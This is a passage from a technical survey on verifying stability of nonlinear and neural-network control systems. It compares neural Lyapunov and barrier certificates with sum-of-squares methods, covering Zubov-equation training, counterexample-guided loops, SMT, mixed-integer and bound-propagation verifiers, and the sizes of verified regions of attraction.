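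Dawson and colleagues credit Chang, Roohi and Gao with being the first to train a controller and a Lyapunov function together, in 2019, which gave a larger region of attraction than with a fixed linear controller. Training can also combine the certificate loss with other terms, such as one that rewards the controller for imitating a slower controller that needs more computation, or for performing well at some task, as in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually run without the equation of motion, so the program then has to estimate V̇ from observed trajectories.

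Algebraic methods have more difficulty searching for a certificate and a controller together, because the two unknowns are multiplied and the problem is no longer convex. Neural training is nonconvex whether or not it also trains the controller, so it can get stuck at a poor solution in either case.

### Making V positive by construction

A function V that is zero at every state violates none of the conditions in the loss, because it never rises and is never negative, but it proves nothing. A common remedy is to choose a form for V that rules out such functions whatever the weights are.

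Dawson and colleagues suggest V(x) = ω(x)ᵀω(x), where ω is a network with several outputs. This V is never negative, but it can be zero at states other than the equilibrium and positive at the equilibrium itself, so the loss still needs a term that pushes V(0) towards zero. A stronger form is

V(x) = ‖ω(x) − ω(0)‖² + ε‖x‖²

with a small positive ε. It is zero at the equilibrium and at least ε‖x‖² everywhere else. Yang and colleagues also use a V that is positive by construction, which leaves the verifier with only the decrease and the invariance of the region to prove.

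### Training on Zubov's equation

To train a network on the decrease condition, the engineer must choose the states where it should hold, and some choices make it impossible to satisfy. In ẋ = −x + x³, for example, x = 1 is an equilibrium, so V̇ is zero there for every V. The training states therefore have to come from inside the region of attraction, which the engineer is trying to find.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, avoid this problem by training on an equation due to the mathematician Vladimir Zubov. Start with the total

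V(x₀) = ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖² dt

along the trajectory from x₀. If nearby states approach the equilibrium exponentially, this total is finite when the trajectory converges to the equilibrium and infinite when it doesn't. Now compress it with W = 1 − exp(−αV), which maps zero to zero and infinity to one. The region of attraction is then exactly the set where W < 1, and inside it W satisfies

∇W · f = −α‖x‖²(1 − W).

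Liu and colleagues solve this equation by hand for ẋ = −x + x³ and get W = 1 − (1 − x²)^(α/2) for |x| < 1. With α = 2 this is W = x², so the Lyapunov function used earlier for this system can be derived rather than guessed. W equals 1 for all other x, so its graph has corners at x = ±1, which a smooth network can only approximate. For α < 2, the slope also becomes infinite as x approaches these points from inside the interval.

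The training loss is the average squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The function W = 1 everywhere is a false solution that makes both sides zero, so the loss also includes the condition W(0) = 0, which excludes it. *LyZNet*, which presents a Python tool for this method, adds a term for known values of W. The tool computes these labels by simulating trajectories and adding up ‖x‖² along each one. Since W = 1 is correct outside the region of attraction, the training states can cover a box that contains the whole region.

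The trained network W solves the equation only approximately, so the set where W is below 1 is not a guaranteed region. Liu and colleagues still have to prove that W decreases, and in practice they can prove this only up to a level below 1.

### The counterexample-guided loop

A verifier that finds a violation has also found a useful training example. Counterexample-guided training alternates between the two programs:

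1. Train the network on the current samples.
2. Ask the verifier to prove the conditions on the whole set.
3. If it finds a violation, add that state, and often some of its neighbours, to the samples and return to step 1.
4. If it proves the conditions, stop.

Consider the loop x⁺ = −2x + 1.6 ReLU(x), which has no polynomial Lyapunov function in x alone. Let the candidate be a network with two neurons and one adjustable weight b:

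V(x) = ReLU(x) + b · ReLU(−x).

Suppose that b starts at 1 and every sample is positive. A positive state x moves to −0.4x, so V falls from x to 0.4x and the loss is zero. The verifier also searches the negative states and returns x = −1, which moves to 2, so V rises from 1 to 2. After this state is added to the samples, training needs b > 2 for V to fall at −1 and b < 2.5 for V to fall at the positive samples. It might settle on b = 2.2. Then V falls by about 9% from every negative state and by 12% from every positive one, so the verifier can confirm the certificate.

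This loop ended after one counterexample because two inequalities determine the range of b. With thousands of weights, retraining the network may fix one violation and create another, and the loop is not guaranteed to end. It cannot end in a proof if the controller is unstable or the network is too small to represent a certificate. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that this kind of training typically needs a carefully designed starting point, and that the resulting network may be hard to verify.

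### SMT solvers and mixed-integer programs

To prove that V decreases wherever V(x) ≤ c, an SMT solver searches for a state other than the equilibrium where V(x) ≤ c and V̇(x) ≥ 0. If no such state exists, the condition holds. If the solver finds one, that state becomes the next counterexample.

Z3, a widely used SMT solver, gives exact answers, but as Liu and colleagues note, it does not support functions beyond polynomials, which excludes tanh networks and plants whose dynamics include sines. dReal can handle both because it uses interval arithmetic and a small numerical tolerance. If dReal reports that no state violates the condition, the condition is proved, but a state it reports as a violation may only come close to being one.

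If all the networks use ReLU and the plant is piecewise linear, a mixed-integer program can do the same job. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Then y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, y ≤ z − l(1 − s), with s either 0 or 1.

Setting s = 1 gives y = z, and setting s = 0 gives y = 0. The switch s therefore encodes the same two cases as the equation y(y − z) = 0 in the algebraic description of the neuron. The solver then maximises V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x) over the states being checked. If the maximum is zero or less, the decrease is proved. If it is positive, the solver also returns the state that violates the decrease most.

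Each neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of possible on/off combinations. Solvers avoid trying most of them, but Dawson and colleagues report that the computation needed by both SMT and mixed-integer methods typically grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the certificate.

### Bound propagation

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe in their tutorial of May 2026, does not represent the networks exactly. It calculates a lower bound on an expression over a box of states and checks whether the bound is positive. The expression can be the whole decrease V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))), with the plant, the controller and the certificate all inside it.

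The program breaks the expression into elementary operations and encloses each non-linear one between two straight lines (or planes, for operations with more than one input). For a ReLU neuron whose input lies between l and u, there are three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output is exactly the input z.
- If l < 0 < u, the output lies above αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1, and below the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the end points of the graph.

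The program works backwards from the final result and replaces each operation with one of its two lines, depending on the sign of the number that multiplies the operation. This produces a linear function a · x + b of the state that is never greater than the original expression. A linear function reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, and the signs of the entries of a determine which one. For continuous time, the program includes the calculation of ∇V in the expression and bounds V̇ in the same way.

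If the bound is negative, the condition may still be true, because the lines may be too loose. The program then cuts the box in two and tries again on each half. Smaller boxes allow tighter lines, and more neurons have inputs of only one sign, for which the lines are exact. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side. Li and colleagues often prefer to multiply each side's length by the size of the corresponding entry of a and cut the side with the largest product, because that variable contributes most to the spread of the bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

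In a typical run, the program first searches for violations by following the gradient from many starting states. This takes little compute and rules out bad candidates early. The program then computes bounds once for the whole box and cuts the box into smaller pieces only if those bounds are inconclusive. If time runs out, it returns "unknown".

These bounds can also improve the training. They are computed from the network's weights by ordinary arithmetic, so a training program can calculate how each weight affects them. Li and colleagues divide the state space into boxes and penalise each box by the amount its lower bound falls below zero. If the penalty is zero on boxes that cover the whole set, the condition holds at every state in the set, whereas zero loss at sampled states shows only that it holds at those samples. They report that, for a drone moving in a vertical plane, a network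 trained this way could be verified five times faster than one from counterexample-guided training.

### An example with one neuron

The loop x⁺ = 0.9x − 0.5 ReLU(x), already proved stable by algebra, also shows how much the type of bound matters. Let the certificate be V(x) = |x|, written as the two-neuron network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each step multiplies a positive state by 0.4 and a negative one by 0.9, so V decreases at every step unless the state is zero.

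Plain interval arithmetic replaces every quantity with the range of values it can take. If x is in [a, b] with a > 0, then 0.9x is in [0.9a, 0.9b] and −0.5 ReLU(x) is in [−0.5b, −0.5a]. Adding these puts x⁺ in [0.9a − 0.5b, 0.9b − 0.5a]. So V(x⁺) could be as large as 0.9b − 0.5a, while V(x) could be as small as a, and the method can only guarantee a decrease of

a − (0.9b − 0.5a) = 1.5a − 0.9b.

This is positive only if b/a < 5/3. The true range of x⁺, [0.4a, 0.4b], is much narrower. Interval arithmetic combines the largest 0.9x with the smallest ReLU(x), though no single x produces both.

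Proving the decrease on [0.1, 1], where b/a = 10, requires splitting the interval into at least five pieces, because four can cover a ratio of at most (5/3)⁴ ≈ 7.7 and five can cover almost 12.9. A program that can only halve intervals ends up with seven. The negative states are harder because V falls by only a tenth there. Each piece must satisfy b/a < 10/9, so the interval from −1 to −0.1 needs 22 pieces.

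Linear bounds prove the decrease on [0.1, 1] in one piece. Since x is positive, both bounding lines for ReLU(x) are x, and the program gets x⁺ = 0.9x − 0.5x = 0.4x. This is also positive, so V(x⁺) = 0.4x and the decrease is 0.6x, which is at least 0.06 on the interval. One piece is also enough for the negative interval. The advantage comes from keeping x as a variable, so that 0.9x and −0.5x can partly cancel before the program calculates any range.

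Linear bounds work unusually well in this example because no neuron's input changes sign on the interval. On [−1, 1], the lower and upper bounds on ReLU(x) are αx and (x + 1)/2, which differ by 1/2 at x = 0, and the program would have to split the interval.

### The condition on a box

α,β-CROWN works on boxes, but the guarantee usually holds on a sublevel set. Requiring V to fall throughout the box would often be too strict, because V may rise in a corner that the final region doesn't include. For discrete time, Li and colleagues therefore use the same kind of region as Yang and colleagues, the part of a sublevel set that lies in the box B. They check that every state x in B satisfies at least one of these conditions:

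- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in B.

The verified region is the part of B where V < ρ. If a state is in this region, the next state has a lower V and is still in B, so it is also in the region. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value, so V tends to zero and the state tends to the equilibrium.

The next state must stay in B because V is trained and checked only there. Otherwise, a state could jump out of B to a point where V happens to be small, which would satisfy the decrease condition even though the guarantee would no longer hold.

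In continuous time, Li and colleagues instead check that the velocity does not point outwards anywhere on the sides of the box where V is at or below the chosen level.

### Near the equilibrium

The one-neuron example needs more pieces as the interval gets closer to zero. Interval arithmetic needs 5 pieces for [0.1, 1], 10 for [0.01, 1] and 14 for [0.001, 1]. It can never finish [0, 1], because the guaranteed decrease is negative on any piece that starts at zero (a = 0), however short.

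Linear bounds have the same difficulty on a short interval from −h to h. At x = 0, the upper line for ReLU(x) is too high by h/2. Halving h halves this error, but it also halves the decrease that must be proved, so shrinking the interval does not help. Cutting the interval exactly at zero would solve the problem here because both neurons switch there. With several state variables or smooth activations, such a cut is usually not available.

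This problem arises with either type of bound because a smooth system behaves almost like a linear one close to its equilibrium, and a linear system looks the same at every scale. A verifier that needs 20 boxes to cover the ring between distances ½ and 1 from the equilibrium will need about 20 more for the ring between ¼ and ½, and so on without end.

Many verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Li and colleagues do this in continuous time by checking only the states where V lies between two levels c₁ < c₂. If V falls there at a definite rate and no trajectory leaves through the sides of the box, every trajectory that starts with V below c₂ reaches the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays in it. This is enough for many purposes, since c₁ can be tiny, but it does not show that the state converges to the equilibrium, because the system could circle inside the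 small set forever.

The gap is wider in discrete time because a state in the unchecked set might jump out of it in one step. A separate proof is needed that the state's successors remain in the verified region.

Allowing a small numerical tolerance has a similar effect. A sample program in the tutorial by Li and colleagues checks that V(x⁺) − 0.9V(x) < 10⁻⁶ instead of requiring the difference to be at most zero. If this holds along a whole trajectory, V is guaranteed to keep shrinking until it is close to 10⁻⁵, the value at which 0.9V + 10⁻⁶ equals V, but not below that.

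To prove convergence, Liu and colleagues use a second Lyapunov function near the equilibrium. They split the equation of motion into its linear approximation and a remainder, ẋ = Ax + g(x), and solve the matrix equation PA + AᵀP = −Q for P, with Q positive definite. The function V_P = xᵀPx then satisfies

V̇_P = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x),

so V_P falls wherever the remainder term is smaller than the first one. For ẋ = −x + x³ with Q = 1, P is ½ and V̇_P = −x² + x⁴. The solver has to prove that x⁴ ≤ rx², where r is slightly less than 1. Both sides vanish at x = 0, and this is where dReal tends to return false counterexamples.

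Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the derivative of g instead of g itself. By the mean value theorem, it is enough that 2‖P · Dg(x)‖ ≤ r, where Dg is the matrix of derivatives of g. In the example, this inequality is 3x² ≤ r. At x = 0 the left-hand side is zero and the right-hand side is almost 1, so the solver has a wide margin. The inequality holds on a smaller interval, about |x| < 0.57 instead of nearly all of |x| < 1, but this proof only has to cover the neighbourhood that the neural proof leaves out.

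Three further checks join the two proofs:

- the neural function W falls at a rate of at least ε wherever c₁ ≤ W ≤ c₂,
- every state with W ≤ c₁ lies in the set where V_P proves convergence,
- the set W ≤ c₂ does not touch the edge of the box.

A trajectory that starts with W ≤ c₂ then reaches the inner set within time (c₂ − c₁)/ε, and the quadratic function guarantees that it converges from there. *LyZNet* adds an intermediate step that uses V_P to enlarge the inner set before using the network. According to the paper, existing methods often ignore the neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

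This local proof requires the closed loop to have a linear approximation at the equilibrium, which it may not have with a ReLU controller. The one-neuron loop, for example, has none because it shrinks positive and negative states by different factors. But the algebraic identity that proves this loop stable with V = x² covers every state, including the equilibrium. At x = 0, the decrease in V and every term of the identity are zero, so the proof does not need a margin there.

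## Which method verifies the larger region?

When researchers have compared neural and sum-of-squares (SOS) certificates on the same system, the neural certificate has usually verified a larger region, sometimes by a percent or two and sometimes by a factor of four. Such comparisons are rare, however. Most use systems with two state variables, and the best-documented comparisons don't include a neural network controller.

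### Networks against sums of squares

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained networks on Zubov's equation, proved them with the SMT solver dReal, and compared the verified regions with those from a standard SOS search over polynomials of degree six. Each network had two hidden layers of 30 tanh neurons. One test system was the Van der Pol oscillator in reversed time,

ẋ₁ = −x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ − μ(1 − x₁²)x₂,

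whose region of attraction is the inside of a closed curve that becomes more distorted as μ grows. The other was a power system with two machines,

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −0.5x₂ − sin(x₁ + π/3) + sin(π/3).

| System | Neural region | SOS region |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 95.64% | 94.17% |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 85.12% | 70.88% |
| Two-machine power system | 82.52% | 18.53% |

Liu and colleagues do not say what these percentages are relative to. They are probably shares of the true region of attraction or, for the power system, whose region extends beyond the training box, shares of the part inside the box. They cannot be percentages of the box itself, because for μ = 1 the whole region fits in a rectangle of about 4 by 5.4, and the box measures 5 by 7.

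On that reading, the two methods verify regions of nearly the same size at μ = 1. At μ = 3, the polynomial misses 29% of the full region and the network misses 15%. The networks might have verified more with a stronger verifier or a closer fit. The full region corresponds to the level W = 1, but dReal verified the networks only up to 0.898, 0.640 and 0.742 in the three tests.

The gap is by far the largest for the power system, but that comparison is also the least fair. An SOS program needs polynomial equations, so Liu and colleagues replaced the sine with a Taylor expansion, which is accurate only near the point of expansion. They report that raising the degree of the certificate did not seem to help. They could have kept the plant exact by treating s = sin x₁ and c = cos x₁ as additional variables, with s² + c² = 1, ṡ = cx₂ and ċ = −sx₂. The sine in the equation of motion is then s/2 +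 (√3/2)c, and all the equations are polynomial. They did not test this version, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the certificate and how much from the Taylor approximation.

On a system with ten state variables, the region that Liu and colleagues verified with a neural network was smaller than the ellipsoid from a quadratic function, even though the network's average loss fell below 10⁻⁷. They repeated a training set-up from earlier papers, with a single hidden layer that they kept small so that dReal could verify it. The equations as printed have a second equilibrium at x₁ = −50, x₂ = 25, x₃ = −200, x₄ = 100, x₉ = 25 and x₁₀ = 50, with the other variables at zero. The true region of attraction is therefore not the whole space, contrary to their statement that the system is globally stable. The size of that region is unknown.

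Some benchmarks can't separate the methods. Liu and colleagues examine a pendulum that many papers have used to compare verified regions, with the fixed linear feedback

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = sin x₁ − x₂ − (4.4142x₁ + 2.3163x₂).

The test near the equilibrium requires 2‖P · Dg(x)‖ ≤ 0.9999. The only non-zero entry of the matrix Dg is cos x₁ − 1, which lies between −2 and 0, so the left-hand side never exceeds about 0.975. The test therefore holds at every state, and a quadratic function proves that this loop is globally stable. If a paper reports a bounded region for this loop, the bound comes from the method or from the chosen box.

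### The shape of the level sets

A verified region is usually a sublevel set of V, so a method can only report regions whose outlines its functions can draw. Two independent copies of the familiar one-variable system show how much this matters:

ẋ = −x + x³, ẏ = −y + y³.

The region of attraction is the square |x| < 1, |y| < 1. With V = x² + y², the verified region is a disc that covers 78.5% of the square. No other quadratic function can do better, because the disc is the largest ellipse that fits in a square. The quartic V = x⁴ + y⁴ also works, since

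V̇ = −4x⁴(1 − x²) − 4y⁴(1 − y²),

and its level sets are rounded squares that cover up to 92.7%. The same pattern gives 96.4% at degree six and 99.6% at degree 20, but no polynomial of this form reaches the corners. A small ReLU network can compute V = max(|x|, |y|), whose level sets are squares, and this covers the whole region.

If the region is round, the algebraic method has the advantage instead. For ẋ = −x(1 − x² − y²), ẏ = −y(1 − x² − y²), the region of attraction is the unit disc, and the polynomial V = x² + y² covers all of it. The level sets of a ReLU network are polygons. A polygon with eight corners covers at most 90% of the disc, and one with 16 covers at most 97.5%.

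Symmetry can shrink the verified region even more than roundness does. The power system has an unstable equilibrium at x₁ = π/3, x₂ = 0, which every verified region must leave out. A quadratic V has the same value at x and −x, so its region must also leave out x₁ = −π/3, x₂ = 0, although the system settles from there. Polynomials with odd-degree terms and neural networks can both produce asymmetric regions.

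The search must also optimize for a large region. The SOS routine that Liu and colleagues used starts from a fixed "shape function", often one whose level sets are discs or ellipses, and finds a V whose sublevel set contains as large a copy of that shape as possible. On the square system, with a disc as the shape, the regions for x² + y² and x⁴ + y⁴ both contain the unit disc and neither contains a larger one. The two functions therefore score the same, and the routine does not favor the quartic even though its region is 18% larger. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose the shape function.

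### How large an algebraic region can become

A sum-of-squares (SOS) search can directly seek a verified region of large volume. In *Converse Lyapunov Functions and Converging Inner Approximations to Maximal Regions of Attraction*, Jones and Peet prove that the regions found by such a search approach the full region of attraction as the polynomial's degree rises. They assume that the equilibrium is locally exponentially stable and the equations of motion are sufficiently smooth.

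Liu and colleagues point out that the central condition has the form of Zubov's equation, with an inequality in place of the equals sign. Zubov's function W satisfies ∇W · f = −α‖x‖²(1 − W). Suppose that a polynomial J satisfies

∇J · f ≤ −α‖x‖²(1 − J)

on an area that contains the region of attraction, with J(0) ≥ 0 and with J ≥ 1 on the edge of the area. Subtracting the equation from the inequality shows that the difference D = J − W obeys Ḋ ≤ α‖x‖²D along every trajectory in the region. If D were negative at some state, it would keep falling and could never return to zero. But the trajectory ends at the equilibrium, where D = J(0) ≥ 0. So D cannot be negative, and J is at least W throughout the region. A similar argument gives J ≥ 1 outside it. Every state with J < 1 therefore lies in the region of attraction.

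The inequality is linear in the coefficients of J, so a single SDP can find J without alternating between unknowns. Among the polynomials that satisfy the conditions, the solver picks the one with the smallest integral, which pushes J down towards W. For ẋ = −x + x³ and α = 2, the quadratic J = x² satisfies the condition with equality and gives the exact region.

The method misses the states where W < 1 but J ≥ 1. For any small ε, each of these states has either W between 1 − ε and 1 or J at least ε above W. The volume of the first group tends to zero as ε does. The volume of the second is at most 1/ε times the integral of J − W. Jones and Peet prove that this integral tends to zero as the degree rises, so the missed volume does too.

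This guarantee is stronger than the one for neural networks. Liu and colleagues prove that networks converge to W if their errors in Zubov's equation shrink to zero and they meet some further conditions, but training may never make the errors small. An SDP solver, by contrast, finds the best polynomial of each degree, up to numerical error. However, the convergence theorem does not give the degree needed to cover, say, 95% of a given region, and that degree may be too high for any computer to handle. A verified region can also cover nearly all of the volume and still miss long, thin parts.

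For systems with a neural controller, Detailleur and colleagues report that their richer certificates and direct optimisation of the region greatly improve on earlier SDP methods. For example, the richer family includes a piecewise certificate for the loop x⁺ = −2x + 1.6 ReLU(x), namely 5x² − 4y² with y = ReLU(x). Each of its sublevel sets extends √5 (about 2.2) times as far to the right of zero as to the left, whereas a multiple of x² can only give an interval symmetric about zero.

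### A globally stable system without a polynomial certificate

Polynomials do have a limit when the region of attraction is the whole space. In 2011 Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo gave the example

ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y.

The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that it is globally stable, because

−(1 + x²)V̇ = x² + 2y² + x²y² + x²(1 − y)²,

which is a sum of squares and is zero only at the origin. V also grows without limit in every direction.

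No polynomial can do the same job. Choose any α > 0 and k > 1, and start at x = k, y = αk. Solving the equations shows that after time ln k the state is x = e^{α(k−1)}, y = α. A Lyapunov function must therefore satisfy

V(e^{α(k−1)}, α) < V(k, αk).

If V is a polynomial, the right-hand side grows no faster than a power of k. The left-hand side grows exponentially unless V(x, α) is independent of x. Since this is true for every positive α, V cannot depend on x. But then V is zero on the line y = 0 instead of only at the origin.

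The usual neural certificates also fail on this example, although it is sometimes taken as an argument for them. Consider V(x) = ‖ω(x) − ω(0)‖² + ε‖x‖², where ω is a ReLU or tanh network and x now stands for the whole state. The left-hand side of the inequality is at least εe^{2α(k−1)}, while the right-hand side grows no faster than k², because the output of such a network grows at most linearly. The inequality therefore fails for large k. The logarithm solves the problem, but a person had to think of using it.

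The limit also matters less on a bounded region. Jones and Peet cite a theorem that every locally exponentially stable system has a polynomial Lyapunov function near its equilibrium, and this system is locally exponentially stable. They also cite a different system that is not exponentially stable and has no polynomial Lyapunov function, even locally.

### Certificates that give a probability

If random disturbances can push the state any distance, no starting state is certain to stay safe, so the certificate instead gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022) compared neural and SOS certificates by this bound in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*.

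They consider systems x⁺ = F(x) + v, where v is random, and require a function B with three properties:

- B is at least 0 everywhere,
- B is at least 1 on the unsafe states,
- from any safe state, the expected value of B one step later is at most B(x) + β.

Suppose the system starts at x₀ and stops if it becomes unsafe. After H steps, the expected value of B is at most B(x₀) + βH. Let p be the probability that the system becomes unsafe within those steps. Because B is at least 1 on the unsafe states, its expected value is at least p. So p is at most B(x₀) + βH, and the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − B(x₀) − βH.

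Mathiesen and colleagues tested three systems over ten steps. Their network always had three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons, and they tried SOS polynomials up to degree 15. The table gives the guaranteed probability of staying safe, and a dash means the search found no certificate.

| Certificate | Linear, 2 states | Polynomial, 2 states | Car, 3 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS, degree 4 | 69.09% | 0% | – |
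| SOS, degree 8 | 97.51% | 23.27% | – |
| SOS, degree 13 | 99.84% | 68.14% | – |
| SOS, degree 15 | 99.976% | – | – |
| Neural network | 99.997% | 99.17% | 87.03% |

On the linear system, the polynomial of degree 15 gives a result very close to the network's. On the polynomial system, the SOS bound was still rising steeply at degree 13, and the search failed at degree 15. The initial and unsafe sets in that system each consist of separate pieces, so B has to be small in some places and reach 1 in others nearby, which requires a polynomial of high degree.

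The car's equations contain sines and cosines, so Mathiesen and colleagues gave the SOS program linear bounds on the motion in each cell of a grid. They report in their table that the search failed at every degree, but write in the text that it either ran out of memory or returned the trivial bound of 0%.

The network's 87% bound for the car is a much stronger result than the polynomials gave, but it applies to a single starting state and is loose. According to the printed equations, noise affects only the car's heading. The car starts at x₁ = −0.95, x₂ = 0 and moves at speed 1 for ten steps of 0.1, and a position is unsafe only if one of its coordinates is beyond ±1.9. The first step doesn't change x₁, so the car can move at most 0.9 to the left, to −1.85, and at most 1 along the other axis. It therefore cannot reach an unsafe position in ten steps, regardless of the noise, and the best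 possible bound is 100%.

These percentages measure the strength of a guarantee for a given set of starting states, and they cannot be converted into the volumes that Liu and colleagues report. A certificate could give a high probability from a small initial set and a low one from a larger set. The two measures are still connected, because the states from which the guaranteed probability is at least q form a sublevel set of B, defined by B(x) ≤ 1 − q − βH. Mathiesen and colleagues plot the states with B < 1 on the polynomial system, and the set is much smaller for the degree-eight polynomial than for the network, which they attribute to the polynomial's limited flexibility.

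### Comparisons without sums of squares

Some of the largest improvements in the literature are those of one neural method over another. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train a controller and a certificate together. In the first stage, they sample states inside and outside the current estimate of the region and enlarge the training box to include the states that converging trajectories pass through. In the second stage, they use counterexamples to remove the remaining violations.

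The table compares the resulting volumes with those of three earlier neural methods. Its last column converts each ratio of volumes into an average ratio of lengths by taking the square root for two state variables, the fourth root for four and the sixth root for six.

| System | States | Best earlier volume | Two-stage volume | Ratio | Ratio per axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
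| Double integrator | 2 | 130.3 | 302.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 487.5 | 2,946.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 306.3 | 1,169.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 24.1 | 122.0 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 14.9 | 73.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306.1 | 330 | 4.3 |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 | 383 | 2.7 |
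| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6.64 million | 149,000 | 7.3 |

The smallest gain is a factor of 5 according to the abstract, but 2.3 in the table of results, for the double integrator. The largest gain, a factor of 149,000, is equivalent to making the region about seven times as long in each of six directions, which sounds less extraordinary.

Li and colleagues formally verified only the systems with two or four state variables. For the systems with six, they only searched for violations and found none, so the volumes they report are not verified regions. For one of these systems, a quadrotor, they proved that a smaller sublevel set is forward invariant. They also report a volume of about a billion for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, based on a million simulated trajectories that all converged.

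Each method in the table trained its own controller, so the volumes compare whole training procedures and are weak evidence about the certificates. Some of the volumes also have no upper limit. For example, the double integrator is a mass that a limited force pushes along a line, and a suitable controller can bring it to rest from any position and speed. Its region of attraction can therefore cover the entire plane, and the measured volume depends on how far the training went.

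The pendulum volumes count some physical states more than once. In one example with large torque, the final training box spans angles from −30 to 30 radians, nearly five full turns each way, and angular velocities from −120 to 120. One full turn covers an area of 2π × 240, or about 1,508, in this box. The reported region is almost twice that size, so it must include some states more than once.

Li and colleagues reran the 2024 method of Yang and colleagues on the Van der Pol system and obtained an average volume of 1.36, compared with 57.6 for their own method. They left out the 2019 method of Chang, Roohi and Gao because its released code forces the controller's output to be zero at the target state. This is correct for the pendulum, but a vehicle following a curved path needs a non-zero steering input there. Without it, the target is not an equilibrium of the closed loop, so it has no region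 of attraction.

*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) compares its method with two quadratic functions, which it calls "traditional Lyapunov methods". Training directly targets the size of the region by maximising the number of sampled states that count towards it. A state counts only if V̇ is negative there and at every other sample where V is no higher. The paper's plots show that the network, with 512 tanh neurons and dReal as the verifier, gave the larger region on both test systems, but the paper does not report volumes.

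One of their two systems is the Van der Pol oscillator with μ = 1. On this system, a degree-six polynomial came within two percentage points of a network in tests by Liu and colleagues, so beating an ellipse there is weak evidence against algebraic methods in general. They also report the verified region as a union of small squares around the samples. As with a box, the guarantee covers only a sublevel set inside the union, so the guaranteed region may be slightly smaller than the reported one.

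### What makes a comparison fair

For a fair comparison, both methods should certify the same closed loop. Liu and colleagues do this for the Van der Pol oscillator but not for the power system, where the polynomial method could only be applied to an approximation. Li and colleagues compare certificates for different controllers. A better controller enlarges the true region of attraction, so its certificate can cover more states without covering a larger share of that region. Mathiesen and colleagues use the same dynamics for both methods on their first two systems. A test for neural controllers would need to apply both methods to the same trained controller, with its weights fixed.

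Both methods should also be applied to the same area, and it should be large enough not to determine the result. Li and colleagues show that a fixed training box limited an earlier method on the double integrator, a limit their expanding box removes. An SOS search with a larger box, or none, could gain an advantage for the same reason. The rule for extracting a region from the certificate should be equally permissive for both methods.

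The volume of a verified region is most informative as a share of the true region's volume. With two state variables, a researcher can trace the true region's boundary by simulation and see that a method covering 94% of it has little room to improve. With six, tracing the boundary is rarely practical, and one method's region can be many times larger than another's even if both cover only a tiny fraction of the true region. If the true region is unbounded, the comparison should instead use a fixed set of relevant starting states. States that differ only by a full turn in an angle should be counted once.

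A fair comparison would tune the algebraic method as well as the neural one. The networks of Liu and colleagues have about a thousand adjustable weights, while a degree-six polynomial in two variables that is zero at the origin has at most 27 coefficients. Liu and colleagues trained their networks on an equation that describes the whole region, whereas the SOS routine enlarged a fixed shape inside it. They cite Jones and Peet's method, the algebraic method most similar to their own, as closely related work but do not include it in their results. Mathiesen and colleagues are more thorough in one respect, because they show how the SOS result changes with the polynomial's degree.

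Neural results also depend on the random start of training. Li and colleagues ran each method five times, and on the small-torque pendulum one of the earlier methods succeeded in only two runs. For the planar quadrotor, the volume of the region verified by their own method varied by about 70% of its average. An SDP solver gives essentially the same answer every time, so a fair comparison should include the failed training runs as well as the average region.

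None of these studies gave the two methods equal computing time. Mathiesen and colleagues trained the network for hours on a linear system that the SOS program solved in minutes. For the car model, the SOS program failed on a computer with 16 GB of memory. Verifying a larger region with more computing is an advantage if the proof only has to be done once, but it does not show which method would verify more with the same resources.

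## Which method reaches larger systems and networks?

A closed loop can be large because the plant has many state variables, the controller has many neurons, or the certificate has many coefficients or weights. Algebraic methods have proved stability for controllers with several hundred neurons, but only with quadratic polynomials. Neural methods can verify certificates that have hundreds of neurons, but on general nonlinear plants their proofs rarely go beyond six state variables. The proofs for thousands of state variables rely on a special property of the plant.

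### How the algebraic search grows

The Gram matrix of a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables has

C(n + d, d) = (n + d)! / (n! d!)

rows. For degree six (d = 3), that is 10 rows for two variables, 84 for six and 455 for twelve. At a fixed degree this growth is polynomial, since doubling n multiplies the number of rows by less than 2ᵈ. Raising the degree costs more. With twelve variables, going from degree six to degree twelve takes the matrix from 455 rows to 18,564.

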